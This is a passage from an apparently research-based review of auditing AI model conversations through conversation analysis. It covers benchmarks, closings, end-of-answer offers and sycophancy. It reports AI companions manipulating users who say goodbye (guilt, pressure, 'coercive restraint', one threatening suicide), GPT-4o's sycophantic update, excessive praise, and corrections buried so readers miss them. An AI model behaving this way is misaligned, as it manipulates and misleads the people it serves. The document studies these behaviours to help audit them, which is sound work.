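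The low score for repetition may also be due to the test phrases. Phrases such as "What did you say?" and "I didn't hear you" are complaints about hearing, and in speech the natural response is to repeat what was said. In a text chat, the user can look up the screen. Someone who types "What did you say?" may well want a clearer version, which is how the helpline worker took the caller's "Sorry?", but only a full or partial repeat passes the test. Some of the 79% who failed may have interpreted the request sensibly but for the wrong medium.

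Similarly, a model could fail on the Wikipedia passages without making anything up. The prompt told models to say they didn't know the answer when the passage didn't contain it. Moore and colleagues call the answers models gave anyway hallucinations, but the judge's label shows only that the model answered. A model that disobeyed the instruction and gave a correct answer from its training would also fail.

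The instructions probably affected other results too. Asking for about one sentence leaves little room for extra explanation or an offer at the end, so the same models might do worse after a closer in ordinary use. In the complex set, the prompt told the model to collect a list of details. When a user corrected a request, models often asked for details they already had, and Qwen 3B passed only 35% of these items. The models may handle corrections poorly, or they may have followed the list too rigidly. Rerunning the items without the role play would help separate these explanations.

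Individual scores are also imprecise. Most patterns have 20 items in each set, so one item is worth five percentage points. If a model passes 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 39% to 78%. A gap of 10 or 15 points between two models on a single pattern is therefore very weak evidence that they differ.

For an audit of training artifacts, the biggest problem is the pass rule for sequence closers, which accepts both a pre-closing and a change of topic. In the conversation about eggs, the assistant replies to "no thanks, got it" with "You're welcome! Are you making breakfast or a salad?" A judge could label the first sentence a response to thanks and the second a new topic, and both labels pass. A specific offer such as "Would you like some tips on peeling?" fits the label for offers of help, which does not pass, but a judge could also label it a pre-closing,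 which would pass.

NC-Bench therefore measures whether a model stops explaining, but it is a poor guide to whether the model lets the user end the conversation. A model could pass every closer test and still reopen every conversation with a new question or offer. Since the data and code are public, an auditor could keep the dialogues and write a stricter rule that counts those questions and offers separately.

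These simplifications give every model the same context and let anyone repeat the test. Real logs don't allow such a clean comparison, because different users say different things to different models. But the test dialogue ends with the model's turn, so there is no user reply to show whether a second explanation was annoying or welcome. The next-turn proof procedure needs that reply, so the test uses the pass rule instead.

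The choice of models is a further limit. Six of the seven are small open models, and the other is the smallest in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 series. Nobody seems to have published NC-Bench scores for the leading text models of late 2026, and the closest recent results come from tests of speech.

### Tests of timing in speech

A voice assistant has to judge when to speak as well as what to say. *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak* (Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter, 2024) tests whether language models can tell from the words alone where a unit of talk ends and a listener may respond.

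The Tufts University team played 55 turns from recorded student conversations to 118 listeners, who said "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt a response was possible. A place counted as an opportunity to speak if more than 30% of them responded there. Models then read the same turns one word at a time and decided after each word whether a listener could speak. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of about 0.15 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's guesses that were right with the share of all the opportunities that it found. No other model reached 0.07.

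The listeners had an advantage because they heard the speaker's voice. However, de Ruiter had found in earlier experiments that people can still predict the end of a turn when the pitch is flattened, but do worse when the words are unrecognisable. In Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job of knowing when*, the researchers explain that models are trained mostly on written text, with little transcribed conversation. If so, the weakness comes from pretraining rather than post-training.

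A follow-up paper, *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026), suggests that models contain more of the relevant information than their answers show. Umair and de Ruiter first tried asking six open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The best scored 0.22 on a variant of F1 that penalises false alarms more heavily. Flagging every position would have scored about 0.19. Fine-tuning a model on the task raised the best score only to 0.27.

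They then used a model's predictions instead of asking for its judgment. After each word, a model with eight billion parameters wrote 25 possible continuations of the turn, and a program measured how much these differed in meaning. A sudden change in this variation counted as an opportunity to speak. This method averaged about 0.55 on the same measure, and two continuations worked almost as well as 25. The dataset is small and all in English, but the result is a warning for anyone who uses an LLM judge, because a model's verdict on a transcript can be poor even when its predictions contain the information needed for a better one.

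*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests current commercial systems. It is a benchmark for voice models that can listen while they speak, and it comes from research on interactional competence, a field close to CA that studies how well people, often language learners, take part in conversation. It has 4,691 items, a little over half of them from real recordings, and covers eight actions, including waiting, taking a turn and stopping. Each action gets two scores, one for whether the model did the right thing at the right moment and one for whether its later behaviour was consistent with that action.

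The four closed systems, including GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, stopped speaking every time a user interrupted them, but they took the turn on time in only 27.5% to 41.3% of cases. When they did, about four in five responses addressed what the user wanted.

The second score reveals a failure that checking timing alone would miss. In some items, the user says something during the model's turn that calls for a shorter or simpler version. The models usually kept talking, which was correct, but only about 5% of those responses became shorter or simpler. This resembles the extra answers in NC-Bench, since in both tests the model continues as if the user had said nothing important. The cause may be quite different, though, because a voice model has to revise a response while still producing it, whereas a text model reads the user's message before it starts to write.

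*DuplexAct* also tested Raon-SpeechChat, an open model trained specifically to produce short signals such as "mm hm". It produced them at the right moment in 31% of cases, while no other system exceeded 6.2%. Dong and colleagues found similar strengths in a model trained on interruptions. Models seem to learn the conversational behaviour they are trained for and little else, although these two differ from the others in more than their training data.

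### Detectors that search logs

A detector works on conversations that have already taken place. In *Mm, Wat?* (Dutch for "Mm, what?"), Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025) built one for *other-initiated repair*, which a listener starts and the original speaker completes. They want to help conversational agents notice when a user hasn't understood them. An auditor could use the same kind of tool to find where users had trouble with an assistant's turn.

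The detector classifies whether a short stretch of talk starts a repair. Many of its features come from CA research. It extracts grammatical patterns, question marks and repetitions of earlier talk from the words, and pitch, loudness, voice quality and pauses longer than 200 milliseconds from the sound. It combines these with numerical representations of the text and audio from two pretrained models. It also uses the surrounding turns, including later ones.

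The data come from 19 pairs of Dutch speakers who stood face to face and described unusual geometric objects to each other. Other researchers had already marked 293 repair initiations in the recordings, and Ngo and colleagues added 306 ordinary stretches for comparison. Ngo and colleagues give the total as 712, which doesn't match these figures. The full detector reached an F1 score of 94.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. The pretrained text model on its own scored 78.9, and the hand-designed word features scored 80.4.

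Context accounted for much of the improvement. The detector scored 83.6 without the surrounding turns. Adding only the earlier turns or only the later ones did not help, but adding two on each side raised the score to 94.6. Like an analyst, the detector did best when it had both what a turn responded to and how the next speaker treated it. An auditor working from a finished log has the later turns, which aren't yet available to an agent in a live conversation.

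The detector's flags would be less reliable on real logs. Ngo and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of repairs and ordinary stretches of talk, and they warn that repairs are much rarer in natural conversation. Their figures imply that the detector wrongly flags about 7% of ordinary talk. If 20 turns in a log of 1,000 started a repair, then at the same error rates the detector would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag about 69 other turns, so nearly four in five of its flags would be wrong.

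A version for text chat would also lose the pauses, pitch and loudness. In 252 of the 293 repairs, the listener offered an interpretation for the speaker to confirm, such as "horizontally?" after an unclear description. Users of an assistant may be more likely to type "that's not what I asked". A closer precedent is a system that Sviatlana Höhn built in 2017 to recognise repair in text chats between native and non-native speakers of German.

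Even an unreliable detector can help an analyst build a collection. Reading 88 flagged turns is much quicker than reading 1,000, and the analyst can discard false alarms by checking each flagged turn in context. Missed cases are harder to deal with because nobody sees them. Ngo and colleagues' detector missed "sorry again?", an obvious request for repair that the speaker delivered without much emphasis. An auditor should therefore also read a random sample of the unflagged turns and look for kinds of trouble that the detector's designers didn't anticipate.

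## How assistants respond when a user ends a conversation

NC-Bench passes a model that changes the subject after a user says "got it", so its scores don't measure whether an assistant lets people end a conversation. To judge that, an auditor needs to know how people normally end conversations, which Schegloff and Sacks described in 1973 using recordings, mostly of telephone calls.

### Why a conversation cannot simply stop

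Whenever a speaker finishes a turn, the turn-taking rules allow someone else to start one. The rules don't provide for ending, so in principle the turns could go on forever. A speaker can't solve this by just stopping, because the other person may take the silence for anger or rudeness. The *closing problem* is how both parties can together reach a point where one of them finishes, the other doesn't need to speak, and neither hears the silence as a missing reply.

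The usual solution is a *terminal exchange*, an adjacency pair such as "bye" and "bye". It takes two turns because the first speaker only proposes to end the conversation now, and the second speaker's reply shows that they have understood and agree. Saying goodbye and hanging up before the other person can answer is a different act, and usually a hostile one.

Speakers give notice before a terminal exchange because a sudden goodbye would shut out things people still want to mention. People often come to a conversation with something to say and hold it back until it fits what someone else has said, and the right moment may never come. Schegloff and Sacks cite a group of engineering students at Columbia University who met their dean to air complaints but never raised them. One of the students explained that the conversation never got around to it.

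Speakers can move toward ending a conversation with a pre-closing. At the end of a topic, one speaker says only "well" or "okay", taking a turn without adding anything. The other person may then raise something new without seeming to change the subject, or may also pass by saying "okay" back. Two passes in a row begin the closing, and the goodbyes follow. The conversation will end unless somebody has a reason to continue it, but people often have one. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing is on page 20.

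Other pre-closings state a reason for ending the conversation. "I gotta go" can interrupt a topic, and it doesn't invite more talk, though it can't prevent it. Speakers also find reasons in what they learned earlier in the call. One caller had heard that the other person was watching the television series *Daktari*, and ended the call by offering to let them get back to it.

People can reopen a conversation at any point in a closing, but they tend to signal that they are doing so. A caller to a radio station who had already said thank you added "Oh by the way" before praising the new programmes. Another speaker, after making arrangements for a visit, said "I did wanna tell you" and then reported a death. In a third call, one party said "Hello?" after the goodbyes and explained that they had nothing particular to say and hadn't felt like hanging up. Speakers evidently treat a closing as the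 wrong place to raise something new unless they can explain why they are doing it.

### What to look for in a log

This account suggests looking for four behaviors in the assistant: ignoring a closer and continuing to answer, raising a new topic after a pre-closing, repeating an offer the user has turned down, and appealing to the user to stay.

A new topic after a pre-closing needs the most care to assess, because people are free to raise one there. It is appropriate if the assistant had something left to mention. For example, if the assistant has explained how to take a medicine but forgotten to warn against drinking alcohol with it, it should add the warning when the user writes "ok, thanks". In the conversation about eggs, the assistant asks "Are you making breakfast or a salad?" at the same point, but it hadn't left anything out.

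The coder should also record how the user ended the conversation. "Ok" leaves room for more, "I have to go" leaves much less, and "bye" calls for a goodbye in return. If an audit groups these together, an assistant that sometimes adds a point after "ok" will look the same as one that objects when the user says goodbye.

Chat also removes part of the problem of closing a conversation. Schegloff and Sacks limit their account to conversations that end a period of talk. People who share an office or a living room can fall silent and start again later without saying goodbye. A chat thread that the user can reopen tomorrow is similar, so leaving without a word isn't rude and writing "bye" is optional.

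Users may also be less sociable with a machine than with a person. *Openings and closings in human-human versus human-spoken dialogue system conversations* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2024) compared how 47 learners of English opened and closed role plays with a person and with an automated agent. The learners kept more to the task with the agent and tended to be more sociable with the person. An auditor therefore shouldn't fault an assistant for skipping the good wishes and promises to meet again that end a phone call between friends.

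### Goodbyes in companion apps

The most detailed evidence on goodbyes comes from companion apps, which offer users a friend or romantic partner to talk to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a 2025 study that measured how often users say goodbye, audited the apps' replies and tested how those replies affected people. Across three apps, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and were more likely to do so after longer ones. The rest of the study therefore covers a minority of endings, but the user's intention in these is unusually clear.

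For the audit, the researchers held short conversations with six apps. After the fourth response, they sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two coders checked them for six manipulative tactics.

The coders found at least one tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing. The study's overall rate of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the rate to 31%.

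The researchers then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then sent a farewell. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave by clicking a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last, 1,137 people read a brief exchange with a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from the audit and these two experiments.

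| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
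| Coercive restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | None | 0.23 | 45.6 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. The neutral reply in the last experiment was plainer than the one shown, "Okay. That's all for now".

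The apps usually responded to the goodbye, but they treated leaving as something the user had to explain or defend. "You're leaving already?" calls for an answer, whereas a return goodbye would have ended the exchange. An audit that looked only for ignored goodbyes would have missed nearly all of these cases.

Every tactic tested kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. Hinting at one more thing to say worked best, keeping people for about 98 seconds instead of 16. The researchers report a rise in messages of up to 14 times. That figure is the increase over the neutral group, so participants sent about 16 times as many messages. But the neutral group sent hardly any, and people who saw the hint sent three or four.

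The researchers also asked participants how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

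Users' next turns are more revealing than the message counts. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants wrote again after saying goodbye. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of participants replied politely, 31% were curious, and 15% objected. One person whose AI companion had grabbed them by the arm suggested talking again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another replied, "Sorry that's a little creepy". Both replies count as engagement when only messages are counted, although many of these turns, read in sequence, are second attempts to end the conversation.

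The risks to the companies also varied by tactic. Restraint and neglect made people much more likely to say that they would quit the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. Pressure to respond made them more likely to say that they would quit and that they would warn others. The hint did not detectably increase any of these responses, even though people rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

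De Freitas adds in the 2026 summary that curiosity was less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they perceived an intent to manipulate them. In an interview reported by Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), he says people are poor at detecting manipulation in this tactic. If so, a developer can't rely on user complaints to find it.

This evidence doesn't show whether the apps' replies to goodbyes come from training, prompts or product design. The apps use different models and instructions, and on three of them the researchers talked to popular characters. A character whose creator wrote it to be jealous may object to a goodbye regardless of how the developer trained the underlying model. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid these replies, but not which part of its design prevents them. In the experiments, the researchers chose the replies themselves,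 so the results cover only the replies' effects.

Smaller studies suggest that the problem continues beyond a single goodbye. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions kept coaxing them to continue talking, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. With so few participants, recruited partly through their public posts, the study can't show how common this is.

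*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, recommends that chatbots let conversations end naturally and not express distress or neediness when users leave. The automated check for engagement hooks in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looks for similar behaviour.

### Offers at the end of an answer

Users of general assistants have a milder complaint. The 2025 forum post *ChatGPT's Communication Patterns Have Become Problematic* says that ChatGPT couldn't end a message without a question such as "Would you like me to explain more". Other users objected to messages that ended by hinting at information the assistant could have included.

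In March 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model. The announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), described tone and conversational flow as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks". Particle.news reported that OpenAI updated the model later that month to produce fewer endings such as "if you want" and "I can tell you three things that…". Neither source establishes whether the endings came from training or from instructions.

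In *Serious Report*, a user of the later GPT-5.6 still complains that a large share of responses end with two or three follow-up suggestions. Forum posts are poor evidence of how often this happens, since people who like the suggestions have little reason to post. But they do suggest that removing one phrasing may leave the underlying habit in place.

A user can decide whether to accept an ordinary offer, such as "Would you like an example?", because they know what they will get. A teaser, such as "I can tell you three things that…", withholds this, so the user has to reply to find out whether it was worth having. It resembles the "one more thing" that kept people in the conversation longest in the companion experiments. Nobody has shown that it has the same effect in a general assistant, where it often follows an answer rather than a goodbye.

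Nobody seems to have published a count of end-of-answer offers in current assistants, broken down by position. The closest measurement comes from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), which uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. A language model searched 9,410 assistant turns for proposals about what the assistant would do next, and a second model checked the candidates. They found 395, or about one for every 24 turns. This count includes proposals from anywhere in a turn, and it may miss vague offers such as "Anything else?". Much of the collection comes from models that OpenAI has since replaced.

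The same analysis gives the best available evidence on whether users take up what an assistant proposes.

| What the user did next | Share of 395 proposals |
|---|---|
| Went along with it without saying so | 41.3% |
| Neither acknowledged it nor built on it | 24.3% |
| Revised it | 21.5% |
| Accepted it explicitly | 7.3% |
| Rejected it | 3.5% |

Nearly half of the proposals led to some form of acceptance, so not every offer was padding. Users rarely rejected a proposal outright and were seven times as likely to ignore it. Structural preference would predict this, since a user in a chat can avoid declining by typing the next question. An auditor who counted only refusals would greatly underestimate how many offers were unwanted.

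The figures probably also make proposals look more welcome than they are. The sample includes only turns that a user replied to, in conversations with at least three user messages, so it leaves out cases where someone read "Would you like a summary?" and closed the window.

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) compared users' replies to a model's curiosity-oriented questions with their replies to its other questions. In three of the four collections of conversations, replies to the curious questions were generally longer and more exploratory. The study compared kinds of question, so it doesn't show whether users would have been better off if the assistant had asked nothing. The replies may also have been longer only because the questions needed longer answers.

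End-of-answer offers cause another problem that neither analysis measures. Schegloff and Sacks point out that "okay" doesn't work as a pre-closing when it follows the first half of an adjacency pair. If an assistant finishes with "Would you like an example?" and the user types "ok", the user seems to have accepted, and the assistant will probably produce an example even if the user meant that the answer was enough. When every answer ends with an offer, users lose the shortest way to finish and have to write "no thanks, got it" or leave. Coders face the same ambiguity and may record an acceptance when the user meant to end the conversation.

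### Position as the test

An auditor can't tell whether an offer is useful from its wording alone. "Would you like me to draft the email?" may be very helpful in one conversation and an interruption in another. The table lists questions an auditor can ask at each position, with invented examples.

| Where the offer comes | When it fits | When it is a candidate artifact |
|---|---|---|
| After a complete answer | The request was vague, and the offer names a likely next step | The same kind of offer follows every answer, however simple |
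| After "got it" | The user is partway through a task, and the assistant asks whether to go on | The task is finished, and the question opens another |
| After "ok, thanks, that's all" | The assistant left out something the user needs to know | The assistant suggests a related topic |
| After "no thanks" | Something has changed since the refusal | The assistant makes the same offer in new words |
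| After "bye" | The user would come to harm without one more piece of information | The assistant asks a question or hints at something more |

In the first row, a single case is rarely enough to show an artifact. One offer of peeling tips after a question about eggs is harmless, but offers that don't vary with the request are evidence of an artifact. A single case in the lower rows is stronger evidence, because the user has already indicated what they want.

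An auditor can find cases by their position in the conversation, but still has to consider what the user needs. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations about suicidal thoughts. A simulated user refused suggestions to seek outside help up to ten times and later changed the topic. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through nearly all ten refusals. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in 82.5% to 100% of their replies during the refusals.

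In a crisis, it may be right to repeat a recommendation or offer to keep talking, even though the repeated recommendations would count as artifacts if judged by position alone, and the offers might too. But the chatbots handled refusals poorly. Someone who repeats an offer after a refusal would normally consider the reason for it, and these chatbots hardly ever tried to find out what it was. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 2% asked what was making that difficult.

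### Conversation length and imitation

Two other studies bear on endings, though their results could easily be mistaken for effects of reward training. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users who had reported, or whose families had reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. (The lead author is Jared Moore, not the Robert Moore who worked on NC-Bench.) All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, and the researchers tested whether each code predicted how many messages remained in the conversation.

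Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. These associations don't establish that the messages kept people talking.

The regression can't show that romantic messages and claims of sentience prolong conversations, because it controls for each message's relative position, meaning how far through the conversation it came. At any given relative position, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. Halfway through a conversation of 20 messages, 10 remain, and halfway through one of 200, 100 remain. In effect, the regression shows that romantic messages and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. These messages may have prolonged the conversations, or people who were already deeply involved may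 have prompted them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run in either direction. None of their codes covers goodbyes or end-of-answer offers, so the study provides little evidence about endings themselves. It also doesn't compare a model before and after preference optimization, which would be necessary to support a claim about rewards. The section "Testing whether reward training caused a pattern" covers that comparison for end-of-answer offers.

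The second study, *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025), compared 200 transcripts of phone calls between strangers with conversations on the same topics generated by GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two open models. The models' closings differed from the human ones. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people*, Bietti explains that people usually ease out of a conversation with phrases such as "alright, then" and "talk to you later", and that the models didn't do this well.

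The instructions make this weak evidence about how the same models would end a conversation with a user. The researchers asked for 50 turns and told the models not to begin closing too early. GPT-4's first set of conversations contained few of the usual closing features, so the researchers added instructions to end politely, for example by expressing pleasure or wishing the other person well. The models also played both speakers, who were strangers rather than an assistant and a user.

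The study also does not show an effect of rewards, because Mayor and colleagues compared finished models with people and did not test the same model at different stages of training. They suggest that the training data may contain a lot of written and fictional dialogue, in which the small signals of real speech are rare. If so, pretraining would be a likely source of the odd closings.

They also cite an earlier study by Ivey and colleagues, in which models playing the user in chats had trouble reproducing people's tendency to end the conversation. If an auditor tests endings at scale by having one model play the user and another the assistant, the simulated user may never try to leave. The auditor will probably have to write the goodbyes by hand, as the companion-app researchers did.

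## How assistants handle agreement, disagreement and refusal

When a user types "no thanks" to an offer of peeling tips, or an assistant tells a user they have a date wrong, the response is structurally dispreferred. People design such responses in a recognisable way. An auditor can look for the same design in assistant turns and check whether the user is likely to notice the disagreement.

### How people agree and disagree

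Anita Pomerantz (1984), in *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments*, studied how people respond to someone else's opinion. When the opinion is about something unrelated to either of them, such as the weather, people treat agreement as the preferred response. They often use stronger words than the first speaker, as in the earlier exchange where someone answered "beautiful" with "gorgeous". A weaker reply, such as "it's nice", often comes before disagreement.

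*Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) summarizes how speakers give dispreferred responses such as disagreements. They delay, soften and explain the disagreement, and they often say "well" or "uh" and add something appreciative, such as "You're very kind". Many disagreements begin with agreement, as in "yeah, but", so it is ordinary for an assistant to write "Good point" before a correction.

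A common explanation is that people protect each other's *face*, the positive image each person tries to maintain around others. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of how language models answer political questions, cites evidence that speakers in various cultures avoid open contradiction. People also soften their disagreement with robots, even though robots have no face to protect.

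Self-criticism is one of two situations Pomerantz describes in which agreement isn't simply preferred. Listeners tend to reject it quickly because silence may sound like agreement. A user who writes "my essay is terrible" puts an assistant in this position. "No, it isn't" is the expected response between friends, but a user who wants to improve the essay needs an honest assessment.

People who receive a compliment are expected to agree with it but also to avoid praising themselves. A cook whose guest calls the soup delicious may avoid this conflict by saying that the tomatoes were good this year. People also return compliments, so "You asked good questions" may be a suitable reply to a user who has just praised the assistant. An assistant that begins an answer with the same words when the user hasn't praised it is not returning a compliment.

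### What to code in an assistant's turn

An auditor can turn these findings into five features. In text, the amount of writing before the disagreement takes the place of a pause.

| Feature | What the coder records | What to check before calling it a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Opening praise | Whether the turn begins by praising the user or their message | Whether the message deserved it |
| Agreement before a correction | Words such as "yes" or "you're right" | Which part of the message they agree with |
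| Position of the disagreement | How many sentences come before it | Whether those sentences help the user |
| Account | Whether the turn gives a reason for disagreeing | Whether the reason concerns the claim itself |
| Survival of the correction | Whether a reader could say what was wrong | How the user's next message treats the claim |

The last feature matters most when the user makes a factual error. The other four describe how the assistant delivers a correction, and a turn can have all four and still inform the user correctly.

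Suppose a user writes, "I'm giving a talk on why bats are blind. What should I search for?" Bats are not blind, and an assistant could answer in at least three ways.

A plain answer would be "Bats aren't blind. Every species can see, and many fruit bats rely more on sight than on echolocation. You could search for 'bat vision'."

A softened answer would be "Bats are a good subject, and a lot of people think this because most species find their way in the dark by echolocation. But no bat species is blind. You could search for 'bat vision'."

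A third answer hints at the correction only in its last sentence: "What a fascinating topic! Blindness in bats is a great way into echolocation, which lets them hunt in total darkness. Try 'echolocation' and 'bat navigation'. You may also come across a more nuanced picture of bat eyesight, which could add depth to your talk."

| Feature | Plain | Softened | Buried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening praise | None | Mild | Strong |
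| Agreement before the correction | None | Says the belief is common, not that it is true | Treats the belief as true |
| Position of the disagreement | First sentence | Second sentence | Last sentence |
| Account | Explains how bats perceive the world | Also explains why people believe the claim | None |
| Could a reader say what was wrong? | Yes | Yes | No |

The softened answer has most of the features of a human disagreement, and the user still learns that the title of the talk is wrong. In the buried answer, "more nuanced" makes a false claim sound merely incomplete. A coder who had to label that answer "pushes back" or "agrees" might well choose "pushes back". But if the user then asked, "Do blind bats ever crash into trees?", the auditor would have good evidence that the user hadn't understood the correction.

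### What raters reward

Researchers call excessive agreement with users, or flattery of them, *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence that it comes from human feedback. Sharma and colleagues described pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset using 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful responses.

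Later work has narrowed this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the same dataset and two others with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. A rater who prefers agreement with a correct claim isn't rewarding flattery. Rater preference may still encourage unjustified agreement on some subjects or under some rating instructions, but an auditor can't assume it does so everywhere.

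The clearest public case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

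OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up, like a rating of a single response, doesn't record what happens later in the conversation.

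Few developers have linked a change in behaviour to a particular reward so openly, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and OpenAI did not report how much each contributed.

### Measuring praise

An assistant can call an argument brilliant and then reject it, or confirm an answer without a compliment. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) therefore measured praise separately from agreement. They estimated how much praise each message deserved, based on its quality and what one would expect from its writer. For example, congratulations on a simple sum would be reasonable for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer.

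They tested four models on arithmetic, economics, chemistry, moral reasoning and sentences that only sound profound. Overall, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.4, 29.0% for Qwen3 30B and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. (The GPT-5.4 figure may be too high. The same paper gives 7.1% and 15.2% for two equal halves of the test, which average about 11%.)

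The rate of excessive praise varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning and 1.3% of those on economics. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its responses on moral reasoning. In one case, Claude told a user playing a therapist that a shallow justification was a "strong, nuanced answer" that most people wouldn't have reached.

The praise also varied little with what users had written. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the messages into ten groups by how much praise they deserved. For GPT-5.4, the average deserved praise rose nearly 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, while the praise it gave rose only about fourfold. The exact ratio means little, because deserved praise was calculated with a formula fitted to the researchers' own judgments. Still, praise that varies this little largely fails Heritage's requirement that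 a practice distinguish its turn from comparable ones.

Adding "What do you think?" to the message also increased the rate of excessive praise in all four models. An evaluation is the expected response to a request for an opinion, which may explain why the models evaluated more, but not why they evaluated too generously.

Vennemeyer and colleagues counted praise anywhere in a response, so these figures aren't rates of opening praise. Their scale also treats "That's correct" as the mildest praise. A learner who has just given an answer needs to hear that it is correct, so an audit of turn shape should code such confirmations separately. The section "What turn-by-turn analysis adds to benchmark scores" covers the flattery rate from *EUDAIMONIA*.

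### Corrections that readers miss

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) is the closest study to an analysis of how assistants disagree, although it isn't presented as conversation analysis. It tested seven models on false statements from exam questions in five languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms related to it or a professor asked for academic papers.

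The researchers labelled individual phrases instead of whole responses. The four labels are explicit refutation (such as "is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise ("excellent and insightful") and confirmation ("validates your finding").

When the user wanted search terms or papers, 65.3% of responses contained some pushback, and typically fewer than half of those contained an explicit refutation. Of all the responses to these users, 29.4% mixed pushback with affirmation, and most models tended to put the affirmation first. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its responses. Models also pushed back less when the user attributed the false statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

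Sequence structure may explain the difference between the prompts. The expected response to "Is this true?" is a verdict, but when a user requests search terms, the assistant has to add any correction as an extra action. Human librarians might also correct fewer errors when nobody has asked them to check anything. *Pushback in a Haystack* had no human comparison and didn't test models before and after preference optimization, so it can't show how much of the softening comes from rewards.

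To test whether readers noticed the corrections, the researchers asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a model's response to it. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback, and still only 46.7% of the time after explicit refutation.

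Length was probably part of the problem. The responses averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback. The participants also had to pick out search terms, so they had a reason to skim past a correction.

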